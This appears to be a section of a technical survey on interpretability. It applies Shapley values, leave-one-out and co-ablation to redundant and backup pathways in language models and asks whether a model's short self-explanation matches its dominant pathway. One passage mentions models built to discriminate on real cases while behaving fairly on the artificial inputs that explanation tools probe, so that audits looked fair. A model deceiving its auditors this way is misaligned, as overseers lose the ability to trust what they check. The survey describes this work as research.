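An exact Shapley value requires v(S) for every set of players, and n players form 2^n sets, which means 8 sets for three players and 1,024 for ten. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured all 1,024 sets for ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. One head changed the correct name's lead by between about −0.25 and +0.78, depending on which other heads were on. They did not compute Shapley values, but a Shapley value for that head would average these varying effects into one number.

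A set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10^43 subsets, too many to measure, so researchers estimate the scores by drawing orders at random. For each order, they switch the players on in turn and record what each one adds, which takes n measurements. In the example, A adds 1 in two thirds of orders and 0 in the rest, so a hundred random orders would estimate its score with a standard error of about 0.05. Halving the error would take four times as many orders.

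Changing the calculation can also save time, but it may change what the scores mean. Eggen and colleagues, who score words in the prompt, replace the model's prediction with a payoff that is faster to compute, built from attention weights. They acknowledge that the resulting scores describe the model only as well as the substitute payoff does. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates scores for attention heads from the effects of single heads and pairs, and leaves out larger groups. Its payoff also measures how varied the heads' attention patterns are, rather than measuring the answer directly. In the 27 + 48 example, the pairs-only formula would omit v3 and give A, B and C scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to twice the credit available.

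### Applications to neurons, heads and channels

Many studies use Shapley values to score the words in a prompt, but some have applied them to parts of a network. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) is an early large-scale example. The players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a group of neurons that responds to one visual pattern. The payoff was the classifier's accuracy, and Ghorbani and Zou ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average value.

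When Ghorbani and Zou removed the ten highest-scoring filters, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing 20 at random made no difference. The result shows that the method finds filters that matter together, but not that the scores divide the credit correctly, because any measure that put the same filters at the top would pass the test.

Ghorbani and Zou made the calculation feasible with two shortcuts. They stopped sampling a filter once they were confident whether it belonged in the top 100, and they stopped removing filters in a given order once so few remained that the network no longer functioned. In tests on a smaller network, each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster.

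Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, adapted this approach to XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 attention heads. They suspected that some heads help with one language and interfere with others. The heads were the players, and the payoff was accuracy on 512 examples in the target language, minus the accuracy with every head turned off. Shapley values can be negative, so they can identify harmful heads. One head had a positive score for Swahili and a strongly negative score for each of the other 14 languages.

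Held and Yang then removed the heads whose scores were reliably below zero. The largest gain was in labelling parts of speech in Chinese text, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing the same number of heads at random also raised accuracy, to 55.3%, so choosing heads by Shapley score accounts for only part of the improvement.

To save time, Held and Yang stopped working through an order once fewer than half the heads remained. They say this biases the scores towards the effect a head has when most of the network is present. That makes sense for someone who wants to remove a few heads, but it works badly for redundant pathways. In the 27 + 48 example, excluding every set with fewer than half the pathways would leave only sets of two or three, and A, B and C would all score 0, as they do with leave-one-out.

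Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, studied a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated the attention heads in three layers at a time as players, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history as the payoff. They measured v for a sample of sets of heads rather than averaging over orders, then trained decision trees to predict v for the other sets and converted the trees into a formula. Both Shapley and Banzhaf values can be computed from such a formula, but here they used it directly to choose which heads to keep. The resulting pruned models were more accurate than those pruned with a formula that gives each head a fixed effect. Butler and colleagues caution that the method may misrepresent the model when the trees predict v poorly.

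The players can also be smaller than a head. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divided the credit for a single head's output among its three channels: the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query from the current position with the key from each position in the text, then copies information, the value, from the positions that match. Three players form only eight sets, so Saurez and colleagues could use the exact formula, with the same weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 as in the sum. They ablated a channel by replacing its activity with its activity on a contrasting prompt. The payoff was how closely the head's output aligned with the direction in the running state that separates the correct answer from a wrong one.

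In GPT-2 small, the heads that write the name "Mary" depended mainly on their queries, while the heads that make the model less likely to repeat "John" depended mainly on their keys. The payoff concerns each head's own output, so these scores measure what that output depends on, not how much the head contributed to the final answer.

### Scores for whole pathways

Little published work scores whole pathways, and nobody appears to have computed Shapley values for the pathways behind a language model's answer. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) also describe the literature as small in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. Their own method comes fairly close, but they apply it to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina.

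Liu and colleagues score individual paths that run from neuron to neuron between the input and the output. They move the input gradually from a blank baseline to its actual value. At each step, they calculate how strongly each neuron on the path responds to a small change in the one before, and multiply these responses together. The path's score is the sum of these products over all the steps. The scores of all paths sum to the total change in the output, which is a counterpart of the efficiency property of Shapley values. A pathway made of many components would get the sum of its paths' scores. According to Liu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues proposed an equivalent score for single paths in 2020, in a study of how an older type of language model matches verbs to subjects.

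Liu and colleagues compare their scores with Shapley values in a small network that computes a + b − ab. When the inputs are 0 or 1, either input is sufficient to produce an output of 1. The scores match the Shapley values here, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that they always do. They also describe the Shapley value as the mean of a path's contribution across all combinations of the other paths. That is correct only if the mean uses the Shapley weights, since an unweighted mean gives the Banzhaf value.

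In a handwritten-digit classifier, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but had almost no overall effect on the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths included strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled out, so a single score for the whole neuron would have made it look irrelevant.

Computing v for every set of pathways should be manageable. A dozen pathways would require 4,096 values, far fewer than a calculation over every attention head. Finding the pathways is harder, and the scores will depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries between them and on the ablation method.

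Given φ and v, each standard would apply a different rule:

- Dominant pathway: describe the pathway with the largest φ(i), which is A for 27 + 48.
- Threshold: mention every pathway with φ(i) above a chosen cut-off, which means A alone at 0.2 and all three at 0.1.
- Sufficient pathway: name any set S for which v(S) = v(N), such as A alone or B with C, without calculating φ.
- Behavioural: use neither φ nor v, and compare what a reader predicts from the explanation with what the model does.

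## When do credit scores misdescribe redundant pathways?

Credit scores can misdescribe redundant pathways because what each pathway adds depends on which others are on. Leave-one-out scores are the most affected. For 27 + 48, they were zero for A (recall), B (rough size) and C (last digit). Shapley values avoid that result but have other problems.

### Ablating one pathway at a time

Mueller traces the failure of leave-one-out scores to the theory of causation behind most experiments on neural networks, which David Lewis set out in 1973. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. When either of two causes would be enough on its own, the event depends on neither. Mueller imagines two neurons that both excite a third. If either one brings the third close to its maximum, the other can add very little. Ablating one neuron at a time then has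 almost no effect, and a researcher could conclude that neither matters.

Mueller argues that a fast search may not miss components at random, which matters because some researchers might accept a few misses in exchange for speed. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep overlooking the same kinds.

He recommends testing each component by injection as well as by removal. The experimenter ablates the component on a prompt where it is active, then gives it high activity on a prompt where it is normally inactive. A component counts as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. This works well for two redundant pathways, since either one produces the answer when injected. It works only partly for 27 + 48. Removing any single pathway changes nothing, and injecting a single pathway produces 75 only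 if that pathway is A. B and C fail both tests, although together they are enough to produce 75. To find them, the experimenter has to inject them together or ablate A first.

The two tests can give very different results in a real model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared them in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. For removal, they ran the original prompt but replaced one attention head's activity with its activity from an altered prompt. For injection, they ran the altered prompt and gave the head its activity from the original. Injecting one of the heads that write the name raised the correct name's lead by 2.575, more than injecting any of the other 143 heads. Removing the same head lowered the lead by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth.

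Nine heads that help detect a repeated name showed the reverse pattern. Ranking by removal placed all nine in the top 26, the number of heads in the known circuit. Ranking by injection placed only one there, because these heads have little effect unless later heads also process the original prompt. Either test alone would have missed part of the circuit.

Redundancy can also arise inside a single attention head, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head gives each position in the text an attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If the first score is suppressed, softmax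 moves its weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Suppressing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Suppressing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

Researchers often use gradients as a cheap substitute for ablation, since a gradient estimates the effect of a very small change. In this case the gradients are zero too. Let a(j) be the attention score of position j, s(j) its weight, and g(j) the effect on the output of a small increase in that weight. Then

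gradient for a(j) = s(j) × the sum, over all other positions k, of s(k) × [g(j) − g(k)]

For the first position, the second position's term is zero because g is the same for both, and the third position's term is zero because the third position has zero weight. Raising the first score shifts weight from the second position, which is equally useful, so the gain and loss cancel.

To correct this, Edin and colleagues flatten the weights while calculating the gradients. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first score would be 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08 instead of 0. They found this correction by experiment while looking for a good approximation to suppressing several scores at once. They also report this kind of redundancy in all the models and inputs they tested. This is partial evidence of the simultaneous redundancy that Mueller had not seen documented in 2024, but it concerns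 the positions that one head reads, not whole pathways to an answer.

### The same scores for opposite arrangements

If P and Q are redundant, whichever is switched on first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. If the model needs both, whichever is switched on second adds 1. Each pathway is first in half the orders, so both have a Shapley value of 1/2 in either case. But removing only P has no effect if the pathways are redundant, and makes the model fail if it needs both.

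Unequal scores can be just as ambiguous. A, B and C score 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for 27 + 48, where A is enough by itself. They would get the same scores in a model that needs A together with at least one of B and C, so that A alone produces nothing. In that model, A adds 1 in the four orders where it is not first, B adds 1 only in the order A, B, C, and C adds 1 only in the order A, C, B.

An interaction score separates these cases. For two pathways it is

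I(P, Q) = v({P, Q}) − v({P}) − v({Q}) + v(∅)

where ∅ means that both are off. The score shows whether the pair does more or less than the two separate effects would suggest. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either pathway suffices, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when the model needs both, and 0 when the contributions simply add up.

With three pathways, the interaction between two of them can depend on the third. The interaction between B and C is +1 when A is off and 0 when A is on. A researcher can instead give every group its own interaction, which is the part of the group's v that the smaller groups within it do not account for. For 27 + 48, this gives +1 for A alone, +1 for B with C, −1 for all three together, and 0 for every other group. The table of v has just as many numbers and contains the same information, so with only a few pathways an author might as well print that instead.

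It takes less computation to measure how each component interacts with the rest of the model as a whole, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for the heads of GPT-2 small. This measurement is informative, but it can hide differences between specific interactions. The heads that detect repeated names and the heads that push towards the wrong name both had positive interactions with the rest of the model, but their interactions with one particular group of heads had opposite signs. A score of zero can also hide a dependence between components. In the sum, B's interaction with A and C taken together is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, even though B and C depend on each other completely when A is off.

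An average can also hide the fact that the same heads help in one case and harm in another. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated every head outside the known circuit, the correct name's lead fell by 1.44 points. When they had already ablated the circuit, ablating the same heads raised the lead by 1.08 points. If the circuit and the outside heads were treated as two players, the Shapley value of the outside heads would be (1.44 − 1.08)/2 = 0.18 points, and someone who saw only that number would think these heads hardly mattered.

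### Merging and splitting pathways

B and C are useful only as a pair, so a researcher could reasonably count them as one computing pathway. Recall and computing would then be redundant, and each would score 1/2. Recall's score would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 and recall would no longer be dominant, although nothing in the model had changed.

Splitting a pathway has the opposite effect on its total. Suppose m separate groups of neurons each store the fact that 27 + 48 = 75, and a researcher counts each group as a pathway. With the computing pathway, there are now m + 1 pathways, any one of which is sufficient. Whichever is switched on first gets all the credit, so each scores 1/(m + 1).

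| How the researcher counts | Each recall pathway | All recall | All computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, B, C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Recall, computing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 recall copies, computing | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 recall copies, computing | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

With 20 copies, every pathway scores 1/21, which is below 0.05. Adding enough copies will bring every score below any positive threshold, even though the scores still add up to 1. The computing pathway's score falls too, although its role hasn't changed.

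Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found the same problem with a model's inputs. They take two features, X and Y, and add an exact copy of Y. The copy adds no information, but it changes X's score. With two features, X's score is half of what it adds alone plus half of what it adds once Y is known. With three, the weights become one third and two thirds. If X and Y are each sufficient, X's score therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and if the model needs both, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore disagree if only one included a seemingly harmless feature that was perfectly correlated with a sensitive one.

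Guillermo Owen proposed a partial remedy in 1977, dividing the credit among groups first and then within each group. If recall (A) is one group and computing (B and C) is another, A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each. Extra copies of the recalled fact would then split recall's half without reducing computing's. The researcher still has to justify the groups, but interaction scores can help. Neither B nor C has any effect alone, but their interaction score is +1 when A is off, which is a good reason to treat them as one pathway.

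### Credit for silent backups

If Q is a silent backup for P, v takes the same values as it would if Q were a redundant pathway, so Q gets a Shapley value of 1/2 for an answer it had no part in. That score is a reasonable measure of how well the model would withstand damage, but it is wrong as an account of how the model produced this answer.

A researcher can correct the score by changing v. If v holds each active pathway at its normal activity, P scores 1 and Q scores 0. Alternatively, the researcher can average only over orders that put causes before their effects, as Frye and colleagues propose. Since P's activity keeps Q inactive, P would always come first and receive all the credit. Kumar and colleagues object that such scores become very sensitive to what the researcher already knows about causes. This objection applies here because someone has to discover that P suppresses Q before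 choosing the orders.

Scores taken only from the unablated run have the opposite weakness, because they can be identical for a silent backup and an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small constructed model in which the support for the answer is q + (1 − q)b. Here q is 1 if the main pathway is on and 0 if it is off, and b is the backup's activity. While q is 1, the support is 1 whatever b is, so neither a small change in b nor a complete ablation of the backup has any effect. The same is true of a component that does not appear in the formula. The two differ in their effect on the support only when q is 0.

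Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore compares two states of the model:

1. Ablate one candidate component in the intact model and measure how much the scores of all possible next tokens change.
2. Ablate the main components together, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

Ablating a silent backup has no effect in the intact model but a large effect once the main pathway is off. B and C in the sum show the same pattern if the researcher treats A as the main pathway. For example, ablating B in the intact model changes nothing, but ablating it once A is off removes the answer. The method therefore finds B and C, the two pathways that fail both of Mueller's tests.

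Gong and colleagues tested co-ablation on GPT-2 small, treating the three heads that normally write the name as the main components. They checked whether it could pick out the eight known backup heads among the remaining 141. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. Co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect after removing the main heads, without subtracting its effect before the removal, scored 0.758. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, co-ablation's score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

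Because so few of the heads are backups, the top of the ranking can still contain mistakes even with a score of 0.941. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further cases, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.123. The method also requires someone to supply the main components, and it does not separate backups from pathways that were redundant all along, because in both cases the effect grows from nothing once the main pathway is gone.

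The heads listed as backups may not all play the same role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect whether the main heads were on or off. These three look more like ordinary contributors than substitutes. Another backup head behaved like a substitute: its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were off. The two studies replaced ablated activity differently and measured different outcomes, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

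### What replaces an ablated activation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zeros unprincipled unless zero is the component's default value. Averages can be unnatural too. He cites an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, so their average is the circle's centre, a state that never occurs.

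Activity from another prompt has the advantage that the model really produces it, but the result depends on which prompt the experimenter chooses. Suppose recall is off and the model is adding 27 and 48 with B and C. If the experimenter replaces C's activity with its activity on 37 + 48, which is 85, the answer stays the same because the last digit is still 5, and C looks irrelevant. If the replacement comes from 27 + 49, which is 76, C supplies a 6 and the answer becomes 76, so C looks decisive.

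Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this dependence by comparing how removal and injection ranked the heads of GPT-2 small. When the altered prompt swapped the two names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.919. When it used three different names, so that no name appeared twice, the correlation fell to 0.509. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. They also prove that the gap between the two tests can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the replacement moves the component's activity, how far the altered prompt moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. When the altered prompt is nearly identical to the original, the first two quantities are small, so the tests agree.

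Agreement of this kind does not justify preferring nearly identical prompts. With swapped names, ranking by removal would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranked second when the prompt had three different names. A swapped prompt still repeats a name, so the output of the heads that respond to repetition barely changes.

It makes sense to repeat the analysis with several replacements, as Gong and colleagues did with zeros, averages, activity from randomly chosen prompts, and random noise of a similar size. Co-ablation was better at finding the backup heads with every replacement, scoring between 0.941 and 0.974, while ordinary one-at-a-time ablation scored between 0.603 and 0.753. An experimenter can also choose the replacement to fit the question. For example, an experimenter who wants to know why the model said 75 rather than 76 can use activity from a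 prompt whose answer is 76.

### General criticisms of Shapley explanations

Most criticism of Shapley explanations concerns scores for a model's inputs, such as the items on a loan application. Kumar and colleagues describe two ways to handle the features outside the set S, each with a problem. One is to average the model's output over the cases that share the features in S, but a feature that the model ignores can then get credit because it correlates with one that the model uses. The other is to fill in the missing features independently, which can create impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, independent values will almost always break that rule. The scores then depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly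 on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair.

Correlation between pathways is not a problem when v comes from ablation, because ablating a pathway that is merely active at the same time as another has no effect. But ablation can create combinations of activity that never occur in normal use, a problem similar to that of impossible inputs. A model that always recalls a familiar sum may never have run on B and C alone, so its behaviour in that state may reveal little about the normal run.

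Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom. They consider a model that multiplies several independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets the same share of the output, even if one has a much larger value than the rest. The example applies directly to pathways because it corresponds to a model that needs all of them, and the equal shares do not reveal that.

Another objection is that Shapley values don't match what people look for in an explanation. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example in which beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. People asked why a beetle has long wings prefer to cite the temperature, which was necessary, over either mutation, which was not. Shapley values divide the credit among all three. If v is 1 for the temperature plus at least one mutation, the temperature does get the most credit,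 2/3 against 1/6 for each mutation. But recall has exactly the same score for 27 + 48, where it is not necessary. The objection therefore holds for pathways, because a reader cannot tell from a score of 2/3 whether the model could have produced its answer without that pathway.

Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values don't show people how to get a different outcome. This objection matters less for pathways, because an applicant may be able to change an input but not the model's internal pathways.

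In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set.

One of their small classifiers illustrates the first error. It has three inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is the second input, and if the first is 0, the output is the third. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, the first two inputs guarantee an output of 0, so the third is irrelevant. The usual value function is the average output over all cases that match the inputs in S. Knowing only that the third input is 1 raises this average from 1/2 to 3/4, because the first input might have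 been 0. The Shapley values are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, so the third input gets a score for its effect in cases where the first input is 0, unlike this one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of this type with any number of inputs, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

Later papers attribute the errors to the value function rather than the Shapley formula. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) had called the whole approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it counts sets of features that an explanation should not consider. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the errors come solely from the usual choice of v. (SHAP is a popular tool for estimating Shapley values.) *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a new v that requires only testing whether a given set of features is sufficient for the prediction. If v is 1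 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, the three inputs in the example score 1/2, 1/2 and 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires that a feature score 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

The value function for 27 + 48 already has this form, since v is 1 for sufficient sets of pathways and 0 for all others. A, B and C each belong to a minimal sufficient set and each score above zero, so Huang and Marques-Silva's main criticism does not apply. It could apply if v measured how far 75 leads other answers, because a pathway that increases the lead in some sets and reduces it in others could have an average effect of zero.

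"Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning for features than for pathways. A set of features is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Researchers normally call a set of pathways sufficient after testing it with one kind of replacement for the others. A pathway that produces 75 when the others are set to zero might not do so when they promote 76.

The repaired scores do not solve the problems specific to redundancy. Silent backups, opposite arrangements and split pathways still cause trouble even with a v of this kind.

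## Should an explanation match the dominant pathway?

The dominant-pathway standard requires an explanation to describe the pathway i with the largest credit score φ(i). For 27 + 48, that pathway is recall (A), so the explanation "I remembered it" meets the standard.

An explanation can match the dominant pathway and still describe less than a third of what produced the answer, as when four pathways score 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. A stricter version therefore requires the dominant pathway i to lead every other pathway j by a margin m, so that φ(i) ≥ φ(j) + m. Researchers need some margin anyway when they estimate the scores by sampling, because a very small lead could be noise.

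### Ties

Ties are common because interchangeable pathways get equal scores, whether either one is enough on its own or the model needs both. Recall and computing also tie in the sum if a researcher counts B and C as one pathway.

When pathways tie for dominance, one option is to accept an explanation that names any of them. This is reasonable when either pathway is sufficient, since the named one would have produced the answer alone. But when the model needs both, an explanation that names only one would be accepted despite being incomplete. An explanation could also be accepted for naming a backup pathway that didn't contribute to the answer, since a backup can tie with the pathway that did.

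The alternative is to require the explanation to mention every pathway tied for the highest score. A tiny difference in scores can then change the verdict. If two pathways score 0.50 each, the explanation has to mention both, but if they score 0.51 and 0.49, it can leave out the second. Requiring every pathway within a margin m of the highest score only moves the point at which the verdict changes. It also turns the standard into a threshold whose cut-off depends on the highest score. A researcher could instead report that no pathway is dominant, which is accurate but leaves the explanation without a verdict.

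### The case for naming one cause

The main argument for the standard is brevity. If a short explanation has to omit something, it seems sensible to keep the largest contribution.

Schweder observes that everyday causal explanations also often mention a single factor even when several were responsible. Philosophers call the choice of that factor causal selection. *A Disease by any other Name…* credits Hesslow with distinguishing it from causal connection, the problem of finding out which factors are causes at all. Attributing credit scores to pathways mainly helps with finding causes, but the dominant-pathway standard also uses the ranking of those scores to choose which cause to mention.

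Many philosophers have doubted that causal selection has any principled basis. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called selection "invidious discrimination". Franklin-Hall argues in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* that a trade-off between abstraction and stability provides a principled basis. If she is correct, a short explanation can be good in its own right and not just a shortened version of a complete one.

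But people don't usually select the largest cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) reports an experiment in which participants read about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire belongs there. Participants rated their agreement that each wire caused the short circuit on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. The short circuit requires both wires, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2, and any other score that satisfies symmetry would also make them equal.

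Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern when the outcome was good. That, and the fact that nobody blames a wire, suggests that people weren't just confusing causing a problem with being to blame for it. In another story, a patient recovers after a pharmacist and a doctor both approve a drug, the doctor against hospital policy. Participants agreed more that the doctor caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist did (2.5). *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (2021) reports four experiments in which people also preferred the norm-violating factor when they judged the cause of a future outcome.

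The preference reverses when either cause is sufficient. As Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, explains, people then tend to select the more normal cause. He discusses a measure by Icard and colleagues that predicts both patterns:

κ(C) = Pr(C is absent) × necessity + Pr(C is present) × sufficiency

Necessity is the probability that removing a cause would make the outcome disappear, and sufficiency is the probability that introducing the cause would produce the outcome. A cause's score weights necessity by the probability that the cause is absent and sufficiency by the probability that it is present. Suppose two independent causes occur 10% and 90% of the time. If the outcome needs both, the rare cause scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and the common one scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If either is sufficient and both are present, removing one makes no difference, so necessity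 is 0 and sufficiency is 1. The rare cause then scores 0.10 and the common one 0.90.

This could change which pathway people would name for 27 + 48. If the model recalls only a few familiar sums but computes every sum, computing is the more normal of two sufficient causes. People might therefore say the model worked the answer out, even though recall has the largest Shapley value. The experiments concern everyday events, so we can't be sure the pattern applies to pathways.

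Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people's tendency to pick out the abnormal cause is useful because that cause is usually the best one to change. They imagine a reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times a page. An author could get the paper accepted by avoiding the word, but sending it to a different reviewer would work better for future papers. Woodward finds that this rationale and the one based on necessity and sufficiency each fit much of the evidence, but perhaps not all of it. Under either rationale, the human tendency supports short explanations, but not the rule that they should name the pathway with the most credit.

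### A hint that tips the answer

Suppose a model recalls a fact through pathway A, which adds 3.0 to the score of one answer. The prompt also hints at that answer, and the pathway that carries the hint adds 0.5. A rival answer scores 3.2 regardless of either pathway.

| Active pathways | Answer's score | Rival's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.2 | Rival |
| Hint only | 0.5 | 3.2 | Rival |
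| A only | 3.0 | 3.2 | Rival |
| A and hint | 3.5 | 3.2 | Answer |

If v is the answer's score, pathway A gets 3.0/3.5, or 86% of the credit, and the hint gets 14%. The explanation "I remembered it" therefore matches the dominant pathway, even though the model would have given the other answer without the hint. If v records only which answer has the higher score, each pathway gets 50%, because the model needs both to give its answer.

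Other continuous measures do not solve the problem. Measuring the answer's lead over the rival subtracts 3.2 from every row, which leaves what each pathway adds unchanged. Probabilities give almost the same result. If the model has only these two possible answers, the usual conversion from scores gives the chosen answer a probability of 57% with both pathways active and 45% without the hint. A still gets about 86% of the credit under Shapley values.

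The hint's share can be much smaller than 14%. If the rival's score were 3.01, a hint that added only 0.02 would still decide the answer, with less than 1% of the credit. Requiring a larger margin between A and the hint would not catch this case, because A's lead would be even wider.

The two versions of v correspond to different questions: where the answer's score came from, and why the model gave this answer rather than its rival. Hesslow (1984), in *What is a Genetic Disease?*, considered a similar issue in medicine. According to *Comments on Hesslow's 'What is a Genetic Disease?'*, his main conclusion was that the importance people attach to a factor depends on their choice of causal field, roughly the range of cases they have in mind. For example, phenylketonuria requires both a genetic variant and a substance found in ordinary food. The variant explains who becomes ill among people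 who all eat that food, while diet explains it among people who all have the variant.

The same is true of the hint. If we compare the model's normal run with one in which both pathways are off, A accounts for most of the difference in score. If we compare it with a run on the same prompt without the hint, A is active in both runs and the hint accounts for all of the difference.

People would probably pick out the hint too, since they tend to explain an outcome by its abnormal cause. The model needs both pathways to give this answer, but the hint is the abnormal one because it should not influence the answer. An explanation that mentions only A would therefore meet the dominant-pathway standard while omitting the cause that many readers would pick out.

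### One mechanism for a whole task

A pathway can be dominant on one input and not on another. Suppose a model answers 60 sums entirely by recall and 40 entirely by computing. Because Shapley values are linear, recall's average Shapley value is 0.6 and computing's is 0.4. Recall is dominant for the task as a whole, but the explanation "I remembered it" is false for 40 of the sums.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a method that assigns different high-level mechanisms to different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They then tested several hypotheses about what the network had computed by a given layer. One was that it had added the first two numbers but not yet the third.

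To test this hypothesis, they ran the network on two sums and moved part of its activity from one run to the other. For example, while the network adds 4 + 2 + 8, they might insert the activity that supposedly represents 3 + 9 from another sum. If the hypothesis is right, the network should replace 6 with 12 and answer 20. Pîslar and colleagues define faithfulness as the proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

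No single hypothesis about a partial sum described the middle layers well. The network kept the three numbers separate in the early layers and had the full sum by the last, but the change between them was gradual. Pîslar and colleagues therefore divided the inputs among hypotheses:

1. For each hypothesis, they collected as many inputs as they could while keeping faithfulness above a chosen level.
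2. They kept the hypothesis that covered the most inputs.
3. They repeated the search on the inputs that remained.
4. They assigned any leftover inputs to a trivial model, which makes no claim about intermediate steps.

A hypothesis that covers more inputs makes a stronger claim but is more likely to be wrong about some of them. On the addition task, combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the required faithfulness was high, but the difference disappeared at 80%.

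The second task was to evaluate logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. At 100% faithfulness, the single hypotheses covered at most half the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At 80%, every hypothesis, single or combined, covered all the inputs. Someone who accepts 80% could therefore describe the whole task with one mechanism and not notice that it fits some inputs poorly.

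These results are a reason not to choose one dominant mechanism per task, but they provide less evidence about parallel pathways. Pîslar and colleagues assign only one mechanism to each input, and many of their hypotheses describe how far a calculation has progressed rather than alternative ways of doing it. The logic results also come from a small set of inputs with only two possible answers, so some swaps could produce the predicted answer by chance.

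In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that language models use several mechanisms on the same prompt. Their prompts list facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?" A model can find the answer by its position in the list, by its association with the word in the question (a lexical mechanism), or by a direct pointer to the answer itself (a reflexive mechanism). To tell these mechanisms apart, they inserted activity from a second prompt, chosen so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer.

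In lists of 20 facts, the positional mechanism largely controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms had more influence. This general pattern held across nine models from three families. A description that combined all three mechanisms agreed 95% with the models' predicted next-word probabilities, and leaving out any of the three made it less accurate.

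An explanation such as "I looked at the second item" could therefore describe the dominant mechanism near the start of a long list but not in the middle, even though the task is the same. However, the percentages only show which mechanism prevails when the three disagree. On an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same answer, so a researcher would have to measure v with different mechanisms switched off to find the dominant one.

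### Where the standard is adequate

The dominant-pathway standard works well for a short account of a single answer when one pathway clearly gets the most credit. That should remain true under reasonable changes to v and to how the researcher groups the pathways. Suppose A again adds 3.0 and the hint 0.5, but the rival's score is only 1.0. A still gets 86% of the credit when v is the score. It now gets all the credit when v records which answer wins, because A's contribution alone exceeds the rival's score and the hint's does not. "I remembered it" is then a good short explanation for someone who wants to know why the model chose this answer.

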